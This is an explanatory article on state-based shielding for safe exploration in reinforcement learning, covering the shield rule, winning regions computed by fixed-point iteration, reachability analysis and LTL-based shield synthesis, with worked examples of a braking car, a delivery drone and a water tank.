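# State-based shielding for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

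## What a state-based shield is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for their results. A shield is a component that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, both during and after training. A state-based shield predicts the situation, or state, that an action would lead to and allows the action only if the designer has marked that state as safe.

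### Learning by trial and error

The usual model of the setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) write in *Safety Through Permissibility* as $M = (S, A, \tau, R, \gamma)$. The set $S$ contains the states, each describing the situation at one moment, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\tau$ gives the successor $\tau(s,a)$, the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each such move, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that the successor depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

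A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. In this version of the model, every action has exactly one successor, though much of the literature lets $\tau$ assign probabilities to several successors.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The state is the drone's cell, the actions are north, east, south and west, and the agent receives a reward when the drone reaches its target. The agent starts with no information about what its actions do or which of them lead to the reward, so it has to explore,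 which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A crash in a simulator only requires a restart, but a crash over a real street could destroy the drone or injure people.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, so an algorithm may as well try everything. That assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no way to know which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result there, because the agent can only find out by taking an action it cannot undo. It needs information from outside,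 which can come from a mentor it can ask, the solution Plaut and colleagues work out, or from prior knowledge of what is dangerous, which is what shielding relies on.

### The shield rule

Politowicz and colleagues put the rule in one line. Let $S_{\text{safe}} \subseteq S$ be the set of safe states, which the designer supplies. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent has learned so far, and let $\pi_{\text{shield}}$ be a backup policy, a rule that supplies an action when the agent's own choice fails the test. The shielded policy is then

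$$
\pi_{\text{safe}}(s_t) =
\begin{cases}
\pi(s_t) & \text{if } \tau(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \in S_{\text{safe}} \\
\pi_{\text{shield}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The shield uses the agent's action if the successor state lies in the safe set, and otherwise uses the backup policy. Politowicz and colleagues write $s_{t+1}$ where the formula above has $\tau(s_t, \pi(s_t))$. The longer form shows that the shield has to compute the successor state before it occurs.

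*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which adapted shields to learning agents, describes two places in the loop where the test can go. Suppose the drone is in cell 4A, in the bottom row of the grid, buildings fill cells 5A and 5B to the east, and there is no wind. The safe set is every cell without a building.

A pre-emptive shield acts before the agent chooses. It keeps only the available actions whose successor state is safe, which gives the set $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t) = \{a \in A(s_t) : \tau(s_t,a) \in S_{\text{safe}}\}$. North leads to 4B and west leads to 3A, both of which are free. East leads into the building at 5A, so the shield removes it, and the agent can choose only north or west. If it picks north, the environment moves the drone to 4B and returns a reward, which the agent uses to update its policy.

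A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen. Suppose the agent, which sees no list of safe actions, picks east. The shield predicts that east leads to 5A, which is outside the safe set, so it substitutes an action from the backup policy, perhaps west. The environment executes west and the drone arrives in 3A. If the agent had picked north, the shield would have passed that action on unchanged. After a substitution, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose, and what it should learn from that reward is a separate problem.

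*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses the shorter names pre-shield and post-shield for pre-emptive and post-posed shields. The choice between them is largely practical. A pre-emptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input. Könighofer and colleagues note that such "masked" versions exist for several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization. A post-posed shield has no such requirement and works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. The agent needs no information about the shield.

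Pre-emptive and post-posed shields are nearly the same. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows how to convert each into the other. All the choices that a post-posed shield would leave unchanged together form a pre-emptive shield. Adding a rule for replacing the choices that a pre-emptive shield does not allow turns it into a post-posed one.

### Correctness and minimal interference

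Shielding was used in hardware design before reinforcement learning. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed reactive systems, which must respond to every input immediately with an output, and focused on designs too complex to prove correct. It proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small second component, the shield, which watches the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output when it would break a critical property. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a misbehaving program or delay its actions until they proved harmless. Neither is possible in a circuit, so the shield must correct outputs immediately, without knowing future inputs.

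One example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Green may not switch from one road to the other without an interval in which both are red. The controller may be complicated, reacting to sensors, pedestrians and the weather, but a small automaton can express these properties.

A component that always shows red to both roads would satisfy every critical property, but no car would ever cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore require two things of a shield. Correctness means that the design and the shield together satisfy the critical properties, even where the design alone would violate them. Minimal interference (they write "minimum interference") means that the shield changes the design's output only when it must, and then as little as possible.

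Alshiekh and colleagues (AAAI 2018) extended both requirements to learning agents. Correctness now covers every sequence of states and actions that the agent, the shield and the environment can produce together, and it requires the shield always to leave the agent at least one action. Minimal interference means that the shield may forbid an action only if the action could endanger safety. To argue that their shields meet this standard, they show that for every blocked action there is some environment, consistent with the shield's observations and the information it was given, in which taking the action carries a non-zero chance of a violation no matter what the agent does next. That environment need not be the real one, so a shield with a crude model of the world may block many harmless actions and still interfere minimally in the technical sense.

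Heck and colleagues describe the same property in terms of the agent's behavior: a classical shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies an absolute safety requirement. This also holds within the assumed model.

A shield does not teach the agent its task. For example, a drone that hovers forever in a free cell satisfies the shield. Politowicz and colleagues stress that shielding and learning serve different purposes, and that the agent must still learn a good policy from its own experience.

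### Penalties and cost limits

Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning into three families: shaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and shielding. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens, but the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. Even after training, the policy may still accept some risk of a crash to deliver faster, because the penalty is weighed against other rewards. Politowicz and colleagues add that changing the reward changes the problem, so the best policy under the new reward may not be the best under the old one.

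Cost constraints keep safety and reward apart. In a constrained MDP, as the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it, a function $C$ assigns a cost to each move, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total cost stays below a limit $d$:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le d .
$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the constrained MDP among the most popular formulations, and well-known algorithms such as constrained policy optimization build on it. Its weakness is that it limits only the expected cost. If a crash has cost 1 and ends the run, everything else has cost 0, and there is no discounting, then a limit of $d = 0.1$ on the expected total cost allows a policy that crashes in one run out of ten. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) contrasts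 this limit on expected performance with a state-wise constraint, which has to hold at every step of a run.

Many algorithms of this family are Lagrangian, meaning they add the constraint to the reward as a penalty and adjust its weight during training. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these methods often work well in practice but object that they cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

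Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid where an agent flies a drone that must deliver packages without hitting a building or a second drone. They trained one agent with a penalty for violations and no shield, and another with a pre-emptive shield, for about 120,000 steps, and averaged the results over five runs. The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward, but it committed violations while learning. The shielded agent never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the shielded agent, which began with the hardest part of the task already solved because the designers had computed its shield from a model in which the second drone actively tries to collide. The result fairly represents what a shield offers, provided somebody can write such a model.

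The boundary between the families is less clear than the list suggests. Politowicz and colleagues count adding a safety cost to the reward as a way of constructing a shield, reasoning that the agent's policy then contains the shield implicitly. Könighofer and colleagues use the term more narrowly, which is more helpful because a learned aversion to crashing does not block any actions.

### The label "state-based"

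Bloem, Alshiekh and their colleagues simply called their methods shields. In 2024, Politowicz and colleagues grouped earlier work as "state-based" to contrast it with their own proposal, a shield that looks up whether an action is on a list of unsafe ones. The group includes shields that a designer computes from a logical specification before training, such as the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, and methods that simulate an action's consequences while the agent is running, such as Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding. According to the 2024 paper, they all use a set of safe states together with a model or some computation done in advance.

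Some descriptions of shields refer to actions as well as states. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield as a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, with a default policy for states where no action is safe. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer computes a risk for every state-action pair once, before training, and stores the results in a table. When the agent runs, the shield looks up actions in this table instead of making predictions. The term "state-based" therefore describes the source of a shield's judgments about actions, but gives little indication of the finished shield's outward form.

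To judge actions by the states they lead to, a shield needs a safe set and a way to predict the next state before the agent acts. The designer has to provide both. What counts as safe depends on the application, and no algorithm can discover it unaided. Predicting the next state requires the transition function or a model accurate enough to replace it, which Politowicz and colleagues consider often infeasible in practice. People who build shields largely agree. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics, and Pranger and Könighofer, who automated most of the other steps, name the model of the environment as the remaining requirement. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues put it, but it cannot make the drone's vision system classify an object correctly. If the model wrongly marks a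 state as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly into it.

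## The safe set, and the states from which safety can be kept

The shield rule allows an action when the successor state lies in the safe set. For the delivery drone, the designer can use the labelled safe set (all the states marked as acceptable) almost unchanged. The drone comes to rest after each move, so it can go back and forth forever between any two neighboring free cells. The labelled set is not enough for a system with momentum. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while its position is still normal. Safety must hold "in the long-term, not only per step", as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause put it in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

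### A car that brakes too late

Put the car on a road with positions $x = 0, 1, \dots, 10$ and a cliff beyond 10. Its speed $v$ is a whole number from 0 to 4. At each step the agent brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, which changes $v$ by $a = -1$, $0$ or $+1$, and the car then moves forward by its new speed:

$$
v' = \min(4, \max(0, v + a)), \qquad x' = x + v'.
$$

The designer labels every state with $x \le 10$ as safe, which gives $11 \times 5 = 55$ states.

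Suppose the car is at $x = 3$ with $v = 3$. Accelerating raises the speed to 4 and takes the car to $x = 7$, a labelled state, so a shield that checks labels allows it. At $x = 7$ and $v = 4$, keeping speed or accelerating would lead to 11. The shield blocks both and leaves only braking, which takes the car to $x = 10$ with $v = 3$. This state is also labelled, but braking again lowers the speed to 2 and takes the car to 12, and the other two actions take it further. The shield has to reject every action, and no backup policy can help. The mistake was made two steps earlier, when the shield let the car accelerate.

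A safety margin does not fix this, because the right limit depends on the car's speed. If the designer moves the limit back to $x \le 8$, accelerating from $x = 3$ still takes the car to $x = 7$, which passes the check, and the car then goes over. To cover the top speed, the limit would have to drop to $x \le 4$, which would keep even a slow car off more than half of the road.

### The winning region

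The shield needs the winning region, which is the part of the labelled safe set from which some choice of actions keeps the agent in the safe set forever. The name comes from game theory, where the agent plays against an environment that tries to force a violation. Control theorists call this region the largest controlled invariant set, or the viability kernel. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) define the two sets separately in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their safety property is any set of states the designer picks. It divides the state space into winning states, from which a safe strategy exists, and the rest, from which they consider it hopeless to try to stay safe.

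Much of the literature uses "safe set" loosely, to mean either the set of states labelled safe or the winning region. The shield rule is sound only with a set that the agent can always remain in.

A simple iteration finds the winning region by deleting states. Let $\text{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of all possible successors when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the car this set has one member. For a drone sharing the sky with a second drone it has several, one for each move the other might make. Start with the labelled safe set $W_0$ and repeat:

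$$
W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{there is an action } a \text{ with } \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}.
$$

Each round keeps the states that have at least one action whose possible successors were all kept in the previous round. The set can only shrink, so if there are finitely many states, some round must remove nothing.

For the car, braking is always the most cautious action, so each round only needs to check where braking leads. The table gives the largest position that remains in the set at each speed.

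| Speed $v$ | $W_0$ | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| States in the set | 55 | 49 | 46 | 45 |

The first round deletes six states, including the trap at $x = 10$, $v = 3$, where every action sends the car over the cliff at once. The second round deletes $x = 7$, $v = 4$, because the only action that keeps the car on the road leads to that trap. The third round deletes only $x = 5$, $v = 4$, from which the car can brake to $x = 8$ and then $x = 10$ but goes over the cliff on its third move. The fourth round deletes nothing.

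The limit agrees with a direct calculation. A car that brakes at every step from speed $v$ travels $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ before it stops, so it can avoid the cliff exactly when

$$
x + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} \le 10 .
$$

At $x = 3$, $v = 3$ the left side is 6, so the car is in the winning region. Accelerating would give $7 + 6 = 13$, so a shield that checks the winning region blocks it. Keeping speed gives $6 + 3 = 9$ and braking gives $5 + 1 = 6$, so the shield allows both.

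Each intermediate set $W_k$ contains the states from which the agent can guarantee to stay within the labels for $k$ more steps. A shield with a short horizon in effect uses one of these sets, and how short the horizon can be depends on how many steps before a violation it becomes unavoidable. On a long enough road, a car with top speed $V$ needs $V - 1$ rounds, so three rounds suffice here, where the top speed is 4.

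### Why one step of lookahead is then enough

Let $W$ be the limit of the iteration, and let the shield allow an action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when $\text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. The proof that this works rests on two facts:

1. $W$ lies inside $W_0$, because the iteration only deletes states.
2. Every state in $W$ has an action whose possible successors all lie in $W$. Otherwise another round would have deleted it.

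If the agent starts in $W$, then at every time $t$ its state $s_t$ is in $W$ and the shield allows at least one action there. The proof is by induction. At $t = 0$, the state is in $W$ by assumption, so the shield allows an action by fact 2. Now suppose the claim holds at time $t$. The agent takes an allowed action, and all the possible successor states lie in $W$, so $s_{t+1}$ is in $W$ whatever the environment does. By fact 2, the shield then allows an action at time $t + 1$. The claim therefore holds at all times, and by fact 1 the agent never leaves the labelled safe set. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so an agent that chooses randomly is as safe as a trained one.

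A second induction shows that the iteration deletes no state needlessly. If the first round deletes a state, each of its actions has a possible successor that is not labelled safe. If round $k+1$ deletes a state, each of its actions has a possible successor that an earlier round deleted or that was never labelled safe. So from any state deleted in round $k$, the environment can force a violation within $k$ steps no matter what the agent does. This is why a shield based on the full winning region interferes minimally. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call it the most permissive shield, which is unique and allows every action that some correct shield would allow.

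In the car example, the 45 winning states and three actions make 135 state-action pairs. Checking only whether the next state is labelled safe blocks 8 of them, while checking whether it is in the winning region blocks 30. The 22 extra pairs lead to states that are labelled safe but from which the car cannot stop in time.

The safety proof doesn't require $W$ to be the largest such set. It works for any set of states labelled safe, provided that every state in the set has an action that stays in it. The 22 states with $v \le 1$ form such a set, because a car at speed 1 can always stop where it is. A shield built on this smaller set is safe, but it never lets the car go faster than 1. Many practical methods accept some restriction of this kind because smaller sets are easier to find. Examples are invariant sets around resting points and the sets that barrier functions describe. Removing arbitrary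 states from $W$, however, can break the condition. For example, removing only the state $x = 10$, $v = 0$ leaves the car at $x = 10$, $v = 1$ with no allowed action, because its only safe move was to stop there.

### How designers supply the set

The iteration starts from a labelled safe set, which is often a condition on a few variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling study a line of cars that follow one another, and label a state as safe if every gap is greater than 0 and less than 200 meters. The labels can also express requirements other than avoiding collisions. In the thesis *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors) has to keep a ground vehicle within its field of view at all times. Turchetta and colleagues do not assume that the designer can list the safe states. In their setting, a state is safe if a quantity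 $r(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$, but $r$ is unknown, so the agent estimates it for unvisited states from those it has measured.

When the variables are continuous, the designer can't list the states and has to describe the set as a shape. A common choice is the polytope, a region with flat faces that a computer can store as a few linear inequalities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022), for example, tests whether the set of positions a robot might reach intersects polytopes that represent obstacles. The car's sets can also be written this way. The labelled safe set is the box $0 \le x \le 10$, $0 \le v \le 4$, and each round of the iteration adds one inequality, first $x + v \le 11$, then $x + 2v \le 13$, then $x + 3v \le 16$. The whole numbers that satisfy all of them are the 45 winning states.

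Some requirements concern sequences of states. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The water level alone is not enough to determine whether the valve may switch, so the designer writes the requirement as an automaton, a small machine whose state records how long ago the valve last changed. If the shield combines the automaton's state and the water level into one state, the requirement becomes a set of states again, and the shield can find the winning region by solving a game on the combined machine. Like the car's shield, this shield looks ahead. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters per second and outflow may be zero, so opening it can add as much as 6 liters before it may close again. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters.

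Writing the labels is harder than these examples suggest. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods* (Krasowski, 2024) points out that people understand "never collide" intuitively, but road safety also includes many traffic rules, each of which needs a formal definition. Even a collision rule alone can be too restrictive. At an urban intersection, a loose specification may leave standing still as the only action that a computer can verify as safe. No algorithm that starts from the labels can correct this, because the iteration only removes states.

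### Continuous motion and reachability analysis

For systems that move continuously, engineers compute the winning region with reachability analysis, usually the Hamilton-Jacobi form. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The actual unsafe set contains the states in which they are already closer than that. Working backward from these states gives a larger "effective" unsafe set, from which the second aircraft can bring the two within five miles of each other whatever the first pilot does. The winning region is every state outside this larger set.

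The motion follows a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$, where $x$ now stands for the whole state, $u$ is the controller's input and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind or an error in the model. In place of a yes-or-no label, the designer supplies a function $l(x)$ that is zero or positive on the labelled safe set and negative outside it, typically the distance to the boundary. The method computes a value $V(x)$, the lowest value of $l$ along the whole future path if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. The winning region is then the set where $V(x) \ge 0$. For the car, with $l = 10 - x$, the value is

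$$
V(x,v) = 10 - x - \frac{v(v-1)}{2},
$$

which is the room left in front of the car after the hardest possible braking.

The connection with the iteration is close. In discrete steps, start from $V_0 = l$ and compute

$$
V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V_k(x') \Big\},
$$

where $x'$ is the successor of $x$ under $u$ and $d$. The states with $V_k \ge 0$ are exactly those in $W_k$. As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion turns into the equation that Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) solve in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*:

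$$
0 = \min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u} \min_{d} \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,u,d) \Big\}, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).
$$

They solve it backward from the final time $T$. If the period is long enough, $V$ stops changing inside the winning region, just as the discrete iteration stops deleting states.

Unlike the rule for discrete steps, the resulting shield checks only the current state and doesn't have to predict where the learner's action leads. It lets the learner do anything while $V(x) > 0$. When $V(x)$ reaches zero, it applies the safest input, which is the one that raises $V$ fastest in the worst case. This works because a continuous path cannot leave a region without crossing its boundary. In the discrete grid example, one acceleration takes the car from $V = 4$ to $V = -3$ without passing through zero, so a shield for discrete steps has to test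 the next state.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor that learned to follow a changing target height between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 meters apart. All the learner's weights started at zero, so at first it let the quadrotor fall. When the quadrotor reached the boundary of the winning region, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it a short distance above the ground. A check on labels would have intervened only at the floor. The quadrotor never crashed during the test, and the learner could make it climb after about 40 seconds and roughly follow the target after about 60.

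The size of the winning region depends on how strong a disturbance the designer assumes. A large bound leaves the learner little or no room to explore. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, therefore estimated the disturbances from flight data and periodically recomputed the region while a quadrotor was learning to control its altitude. The learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. A bound that is too small removes the guarantee, because the induction then holds for the modelled vehicle but not the real one. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, deliberately gave a standard reachability shield a bound ten times smaller than the one in their earlier test, and the quadrotor hit the ground twice within a minute.

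### The cost of more dimensions

Computing $V$ normally means storing a value at every point of a grid over the state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a computation that took three days for a system with four variables, and describes exact computation as intractable beyond five. Fisac and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem, modelled their quadrotor with only two variables, height and vertical speed.

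The discrete iteration has the same difficulty. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling tried to compute one shield for a line of three cars, which has five variables: three speeds and two gaps. They stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. Cutting the largest allowed gap from 200 meters to 50 brought the time down to 78 minutes.

Their remedy was to give each car its own shield, based only on its speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. At first no such shield existed for any car with another one behind it, because the car behind might ram it and leave it stopped and damaged, unable to avoid a further crash with the car in front. They solved this by computing each shield on the assumption that the car behind would not hit the car in front of it, which the shield of the car behind guaranteed. Computing the separate shields then took 3 seconds for the 50-meter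 limit. For the full 200 meters, one shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for every controlled car in a line of ten.

Other shortcuts also depend on the system's structure. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems into smaller ones that share variables. By 2017, this had made the computation possible for a ten-dimensional quadrotor model. If the dynamics are linear apart from a constant term, polytopes or ellipsoids can replace the grid and scale much better, but their shapes are less flexible.

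A coarse grid takes less computation, but it can leave the computed winning region empty. On a grid, the iteration keeps a cell only if some action takes every point of the cell into cells still marked safe. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues give the example of a point that circles an obstacle forever. Every starting point outside the obstacle is safe, since the circles never touch it. But on a grid with square cells of side 1, every cell eventually has some points that move into a neighboring cell already marked unsafe, so the iteration marks every cell unsafe. When they described the same motion by angle and radius, the cell boundaries ran along the circles and the iteration marked no more cells unsafe.

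The choice of variables made an even bigger difference for a bouncing ball that a controller has to keep in motion by hitting it. With position and velocity as variables, the shield needed 520,000 cells and 19 minutes of computation. With mechanical energy and velocity, it needed 650 cells and 1.3 seconds, because a ball in free flight keeps its energy constant. The researchers used their knowledge of the physics to find the better variables for this example and for the circling point. They knew of no useful conserved quantity for a third system, a pole balanced on a cart, so they ran three rounds of the iteration on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting boundary, and used the distance from that curve as a new variable. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

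## Computing the shield before learning starts

The iteration that finds the winning region needs a list of states, a safety label for each and the possible successors of every action. Designers usually start with only a written requirement and some rough knowledge of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues gave a procedure that turns these into a finite game, solves it once and stores the answer. When the agent starts acting, the shield only has to look up which actions it may allow.

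### From a requirement to an automaton

The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". $G\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step, and $X\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step.

The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is the 100-liter water tank described earlier. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second, whatever the valve does. The agent has to learn to heat the water cheaply, and nobody has told it how energy use depends on the water level. The requirement has four parts:

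$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \to XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line requires that the tank never run dry or overflow. The second requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stay closed for the two steps after that, for three seconds in all. The third line sets the same requirement for opening.

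The method accepts only safety formulas, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. "The tank never overflows" is a safety formula, but "the tank is full at some point" is not, because a tank that has not yet been full could still fill later. A shield built this way therefore cannot make an agent finish its task.

Standard algorithms translate any safety formula in LTL into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads one action and one observation per step and moves to an error state as soon as a violation is certain. For the tank, the automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The automaton moves to the error state if the valve changes too early or the water level is outside the range from 1 to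 99.

### From the environment to an abstraction

A second automaton describes what the environment can do. For the tank it has 100 states, one for each one-liter band of the water level. With the valve open, the level changes by at least $1 - 1 = 0$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$ liters per second, so it stays in its band or rises by one or two bands. With the valve closed, the level stays in its band or falls by one. Any other change leads to this automaton's own error state.

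The abstraction only has to accept every sequence of actions and observations that the real environment can produce. It may also accept sequences that never occur. This makes it conservative, and it is a weaker requirement than knowing the exact successor $\tau(s,a)$ in the shield rule, because a set that contains the true successor is enough. The abstraction doesn't predict the next level, and it contains no information about energy, temperature or how likely each change is.

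Underestimating the possible inflow is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the designer assumes that inflow can reach 3 liters per second when it never exceeds 2, the shield allows for up to 9 liters in three seconds of filling. It therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 90, which is slightly stricter than necessary. If inflow can reach 3 liters per second but the abstraction only allows for 2, the tank can overflow even with the shield running. Overly cautious assumptions can also make a shield impossible. If the designer allows for an outflow of 2 liters per second, the abstraction includes a tank that drains even while the valve is open, and no strategy can keep that tank from running dry.

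### The game

The procedure now runs the two automata side by side. Write $Q$ for the states of the requirement automaton and $Q_M$ for those of the abstraction. A state of the game is a pair $g = (q, m)$ with $q \in Q$ and $m \in Q_M$. One player stands for the environment and picks an observation $l$. The other stands for the agent and picks an action $a$. Both automata read the pair, which gives the next game state:

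$$
\delta\big((q,m),\,l,\,a\big) = \big(\delta_s(q,(l,a)),\ \delta_M(m,(l,a))\big).
$$

The agent's side loses if the requirement automaton reaches its error state before the abstraction reaches its own. If the abstraction reaches its error state first, the environment has done something the designer ruled out, such as filling a tank whose valve is closed, and the agent's side wins. Without this rule, the environment's side could win every game with impossible moves. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the lost states into one error state and all the states where the abstraction was violated into one "paradise" state. That gives $6 \times 100 + 2 = 602$ states for the tank.

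Solving the game means finding its winning region $W$. The fixed-point iteration finds $W$ by deleting states. The table shows the result for the tank, computed in whole liters.

| Setting of the valve so far | Winning levels |
|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 1 to 95 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 to 97 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2 to 99 |
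| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 |

Only nine of the 594 combinations with a permitted water level are losing, and in all nine the valve is locked in the wrong position. For example, a tank at 96 liters whose valve opened a second ago must take in water for two more seconds and may reach 100.

In its pre-emptive form, the finished shield gives the agent the set

$$
\lambda(g,l) = \{\, a \in A : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}.
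$$

In the tank, the observation paired with an action is the resulting level, which nobody knows in advance. The action therefore has to lead into $W$ for every level the abstraction allows.

If the valve has been closed for a while and the agent opens it at 93 liters, the level may reach 95 after one second, 97 after two and 99 after three, when the valve may close again. The shield allows this because each level is within the limit in the table. If the agent opens the valve at 94 liters, the levels may be 96, 98 and 100. The shield blocks this action because 96 liters, though acceptable in itself, is above the limit for one second after opening. The lower limit works the same way. Closing the valve at 4 liters may lower the level to 3, 2 and then 1, while closing it at 3 may empty the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds, 93 and 4.

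The post-posed form applies the same test to the action the agent has chosen. The agent may also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

### What the two proofs establish

The correctness proof uses the same induction as before to show that the game never leaves $W$. This result applies to the real run because the first component of the game state is the requirement automaton, which has read every real action and observation so far. Inside $W$, this automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction has reached its own error state. The shield therefore guarantees the requirement until the environment behaves in a way that the abstraction excludes.

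In the second case, the game has reached the paradise state and is already won, so every action leads into $W$ and the formula for $\lambda$ allows all of them. Taken literally, the construction stops restricting the agent at the first observation that contradicts the model. An engineer would probably want an alarm or an emergency stop there, and would have to add it separately.

To show that the shield interferes minimally, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which a blocked action is dangerous. Its states come from the abstraction, and after each action it moves with equal probability to any state the abstraction permits. If the shield blocks an action, the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does later, and because the requirement is a safety formula, this takes finitely many steps. Every finite sequence of permitted moves has a nonzero probability, so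 the violation can happen. For example, if the valve is closed at 3 liters, a violation requires the level to fall three times in a row, which has a probability of one in eight if staying and falling are equally likely.

In a real tank that probability might be close to zero, for instance in an empty house at night, but the shield still blocks the action.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four kinds of problem. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. In a 15×9 grid, the robot had to avoid the walls and a second agent circling the center, and the shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. The designers used an exact model of the environment for both grids, although the method does not require the model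 to be exact.

Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. Some of that speed came from the ranked lists, since an agent that submitted three actions at a time could update its estimates for up to four actions in one step. In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the shielded robot's reward. In the 15×9 grid, only a shielded agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Shielded agents that submitted one action, or that were penalized for corrections, settled on worse paths.

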